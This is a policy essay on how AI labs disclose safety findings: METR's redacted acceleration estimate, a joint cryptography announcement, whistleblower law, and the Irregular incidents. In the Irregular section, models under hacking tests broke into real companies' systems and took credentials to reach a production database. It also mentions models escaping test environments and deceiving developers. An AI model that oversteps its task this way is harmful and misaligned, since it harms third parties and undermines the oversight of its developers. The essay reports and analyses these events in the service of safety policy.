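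In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidance saying that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law, and Congress exempted such sharing by law the next year. But in late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern.

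Guidance sets out when the agencies won't act against companies, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, which is the best argument for a statute. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. It would also cover coordinated delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. The bill would give a researcher reporting a jailbreak much more certainty, although its protection for delays is bound to attract the objections that Ferguson and the Chamber's panel have raised.

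Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Showing the evidence to one outsider

Sometimes a company shows an outside evaluator its evidence but doesn't let the evaluator publish it. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is a clear case. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were growing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

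Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it to cut most of METR's most informative evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up in AI development would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

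The second reason is a good one, because competitors who learned which uses of AI speed up research most would copy them, leaving the whole industry less time for safety work. But readers can't tell how much of the redaction was for this reason, since the same cuts also protect a company that was preparing to go public. Anthropic could have marked each cut as commercial or safety-related without revealing what it removed.

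Readers are left with a wide range of estimates. An acceleration of 1.3 times means that a year now brings about 16 months of progress at the old rate, while an acceleration of 3 times means that it brings three years. Other scientists might have narrowed that range if they had seen the data. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

Even so, the arrangement let METR compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some redactions matter much more than others. In its earlier report on four labs, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its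 conclusions.

### Announcing a danger without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies told the US government first. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

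Security researchers normally give the maker of a faulty product a deadline, often 90 days, and publish the details once a fix is out. This works when one company can send everyone an update. A weakness in an algorithm affects every product that uses it, including machines that nobody has updated for years, so publishing the attack method after 90 days would let attackers use it long before most users were protected.

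Outsiders couldn't check the claim from the statement, but The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. An official body with its own cryptographers can give outsiders independent grounds to believe a secret result, which the discoverer can't. Anthropic's redactions in the METR report had no comparable second check, because METR's researchers were unsure how to read some of the evidence.

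Secrecy will protect this finding only for a while. If two labs found weaknesses separately, a third with an equally strong model could probably do the same, and it now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. Announcing the finding was still the better choice, because companies and governments have no reason to hurry an expensive upgrade unless they know why it is needed.

### One fault, four disclosures

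In May 2026, models from four labs broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests run by Irregular, a testing firm the labs shared. One test asked a model to steal data from a fictional company, but the company's made-up name matched a real internet domain, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. In some cases they took credentials and got into a production database.

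Anthropic noticed first and told Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's reporting. Irregular told the affected developers in late July. What the public learned came in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Lab | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its own disclosure |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Its own update, which also covered a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute |
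| First week of August | Meta | A statement to the press, after Irregular had notified it |
| 18 September | Google | Confirmation after The Wall Street Journal reported it |

The warning reached competing labs quickly, without the Forum's help, because they shared a supplier that could pass it on. Public disclosure was much slower. On 7 August Irregular wouldn't say whether other clients had been affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had timed its own report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes.

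An evaluator that announced its clients' incidents for them would soon lose clients, so Irregular had a fair reason to wait. But because the labs announced the incidents one by one, a single fault looked at first like several. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four labs losing control of four models is a matter of what models can do, while one badly configured test is a matter of managing suppliers. For seven weeks people had reason to believe that the labs had lost control of their models. Irregular could have corrected this in August by saying, without naming anyone, that one fault had affected several customers, including some who hadn't yet disclosed it.

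Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which draws on The Guardian, reports that Google said it saw no need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies concerned knew. Telling the victims was the most urgent duty. Google also says that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real company's system. If so, the company withheld a finding that other developers could have used, since some other models in the same tests went further. Safety researchers want to compare whether models stop once they detect that a test is real.

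The incident also shows that a warning can be useful without much detail. "Check that your hacking tests can't reach the internet" would have helped every evaluator, including those that weren't Irregular's customers, without revealing anyone's secrets. Irregular now wants clearer rules for sharing information between organisations, with a framework agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as transcripts.

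### When a finding gets out by accident

Anthropic's first public assessment of Claude Mythos was a draft blog post it had not chosen to release. Beatrice Nolan first reported the March 2026 exposure in Fortune. The exposure alerted potential attackers and rivals to the model before Anthropic could give cyber defenders their planned head start.

The draft didn't give anyone the model or a way to attack a system, so the harm was limited. In April Anthropic went ahead with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. Customers and officials learned about a dangerous capability earlier than the company had intended.

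Accidental release is still no substitute for reporting. A draft can contain claims that its authors would have corrected, and the files beside it could have held red-team prompts. Anthropic's mistake also exposed many other files that nobody had decided were safe to read.

### The right to report a danger

An employee who thinks their company is hiding a dangerous result may have to take confidential material outside the company. Three laws limit how the company can respond, each covering a different part of the problem.

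| | US trade-secret immunity | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Any individual | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
| What they can report | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act |
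| Who can receive it | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with power to act | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| What it prevents | Liability under trade-secret law | Retaliation, and contracts that forbid such reports | Retaliation and liability |

The US immunity is part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act and also applies to state trade-secret law. An employer that leaves it out of its confidentiality agreements can't claim extra damages or legal fees from the employee concerned. The immunity's main weakness for AI is that it covers reports of a suspected "violation of law", and a lab that builds a model capable of helping to make a weapon, and tells nobody, may not have broken any law. The immunity also doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't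 protect an employee who breaks into files.

A whistleblower may also have to prove their purpose. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken boxes of company documents and given them to his lawyer asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the case under the immunity. The judge refused because nothing yet showed that he had taken them solely to report wrongdoing.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses the first problem by protecting warnings about danger even when the conduct is legal. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the report's progress. But the act sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers only employees whose work involves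 such risks, so it does not protect a contractor or a member of METR's staff working on a company laptop.

SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes a concern to METR, a journalist or a researcher at another lab. A colleague of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed would need the company's permission to discuss a worrying result with an outside safety organisation.

The EU's directive protects more people and allows disclosure to more recipients. People may go public if they have reported a breach to an authority and seen no proper action, normally within three months, or if they have good grounds to think that the public faces imminent danger. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains a trade secret. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. Like the US immunity, though, it requires a breach of some law.

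#### What companies must report themselves

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but that might not have revealed Google's incident. The act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if it happens outside tests designed to elicit it. The Irregular break-ins hurt nobody and happened during tests, so the labs probably didn't have to report them under this law. The EU's rules for the most capable models also require developers to report serious incidents, but the definition again depends largely on serious harm.

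The Forum wants regulators to keep compulsory reporting separate from the voluntary exchange between labs. It argues that a company will share less with its peers if each message might trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true of near-misses. But a company should still have to report an incident that meets the legal definition, whoever else it has told, because otherwise six competitors could know about a serious flaw that the regulator didn't.

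SB 53 lets a developer cut trade secrets, or details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, from the safety documents that the act makes it publish. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's agreement with METR apparently didn't require this. The rule covers the company's own compulsory documents and probably not a report by an outside evaluator, but an evaluator could ask for the same terms in its contract.

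### Should safety research be closed?

The best argument against closed safety research is that people face risks from every company's models, not only those of the company that made a discovery. If a lab finds a better way to catch models deceiving their users and keeps it private, it gains a small commercial advantage but leaves people who use other labs' models less protected. Secrecy also lets a lab publish only favourable results. If it runs 20 tests for dangerous behaviour and publishes only the 15 with reassuring results, the published results can all be accurate and still give a false overall picture. Outsiders can't correct that picture or catch honest mistakes in the five unpublished tests.

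The best argument for secrecy is that a company can publish a finding later but can't take it back once it is published. Some safety findings are also instructions. A description of how a model escaped its test environment can help someone repeat the escape, and a detailed account of a monitor can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to watch. McCandlish's roadmap argument extends this concern to research that looks harmless, because measuring why progress is speeding up can show others how to speed up. The reported design behind OpenAI's Astra raises the same concern.

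The arguments for sharing and for withholding mostly apply to different parts of a finding. The public needs the conclusion, such as "this model got into three companies' systems", which seldom helps an attacker. Secrecy matters most for the method. Safety doesn't justify withholding both, unless the conclusion alone would lead others straight to the method.

The case for keeping methods closed also weakens over time. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Just Security, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026. If rivals usually catch up that fast, a lab that published its redacted evidence after a year would mostly tell them what they had already worked out, and other scientists could check its conclusions. Working attacks with no fix, and the cryptographic methods, would have to stay secret longer.
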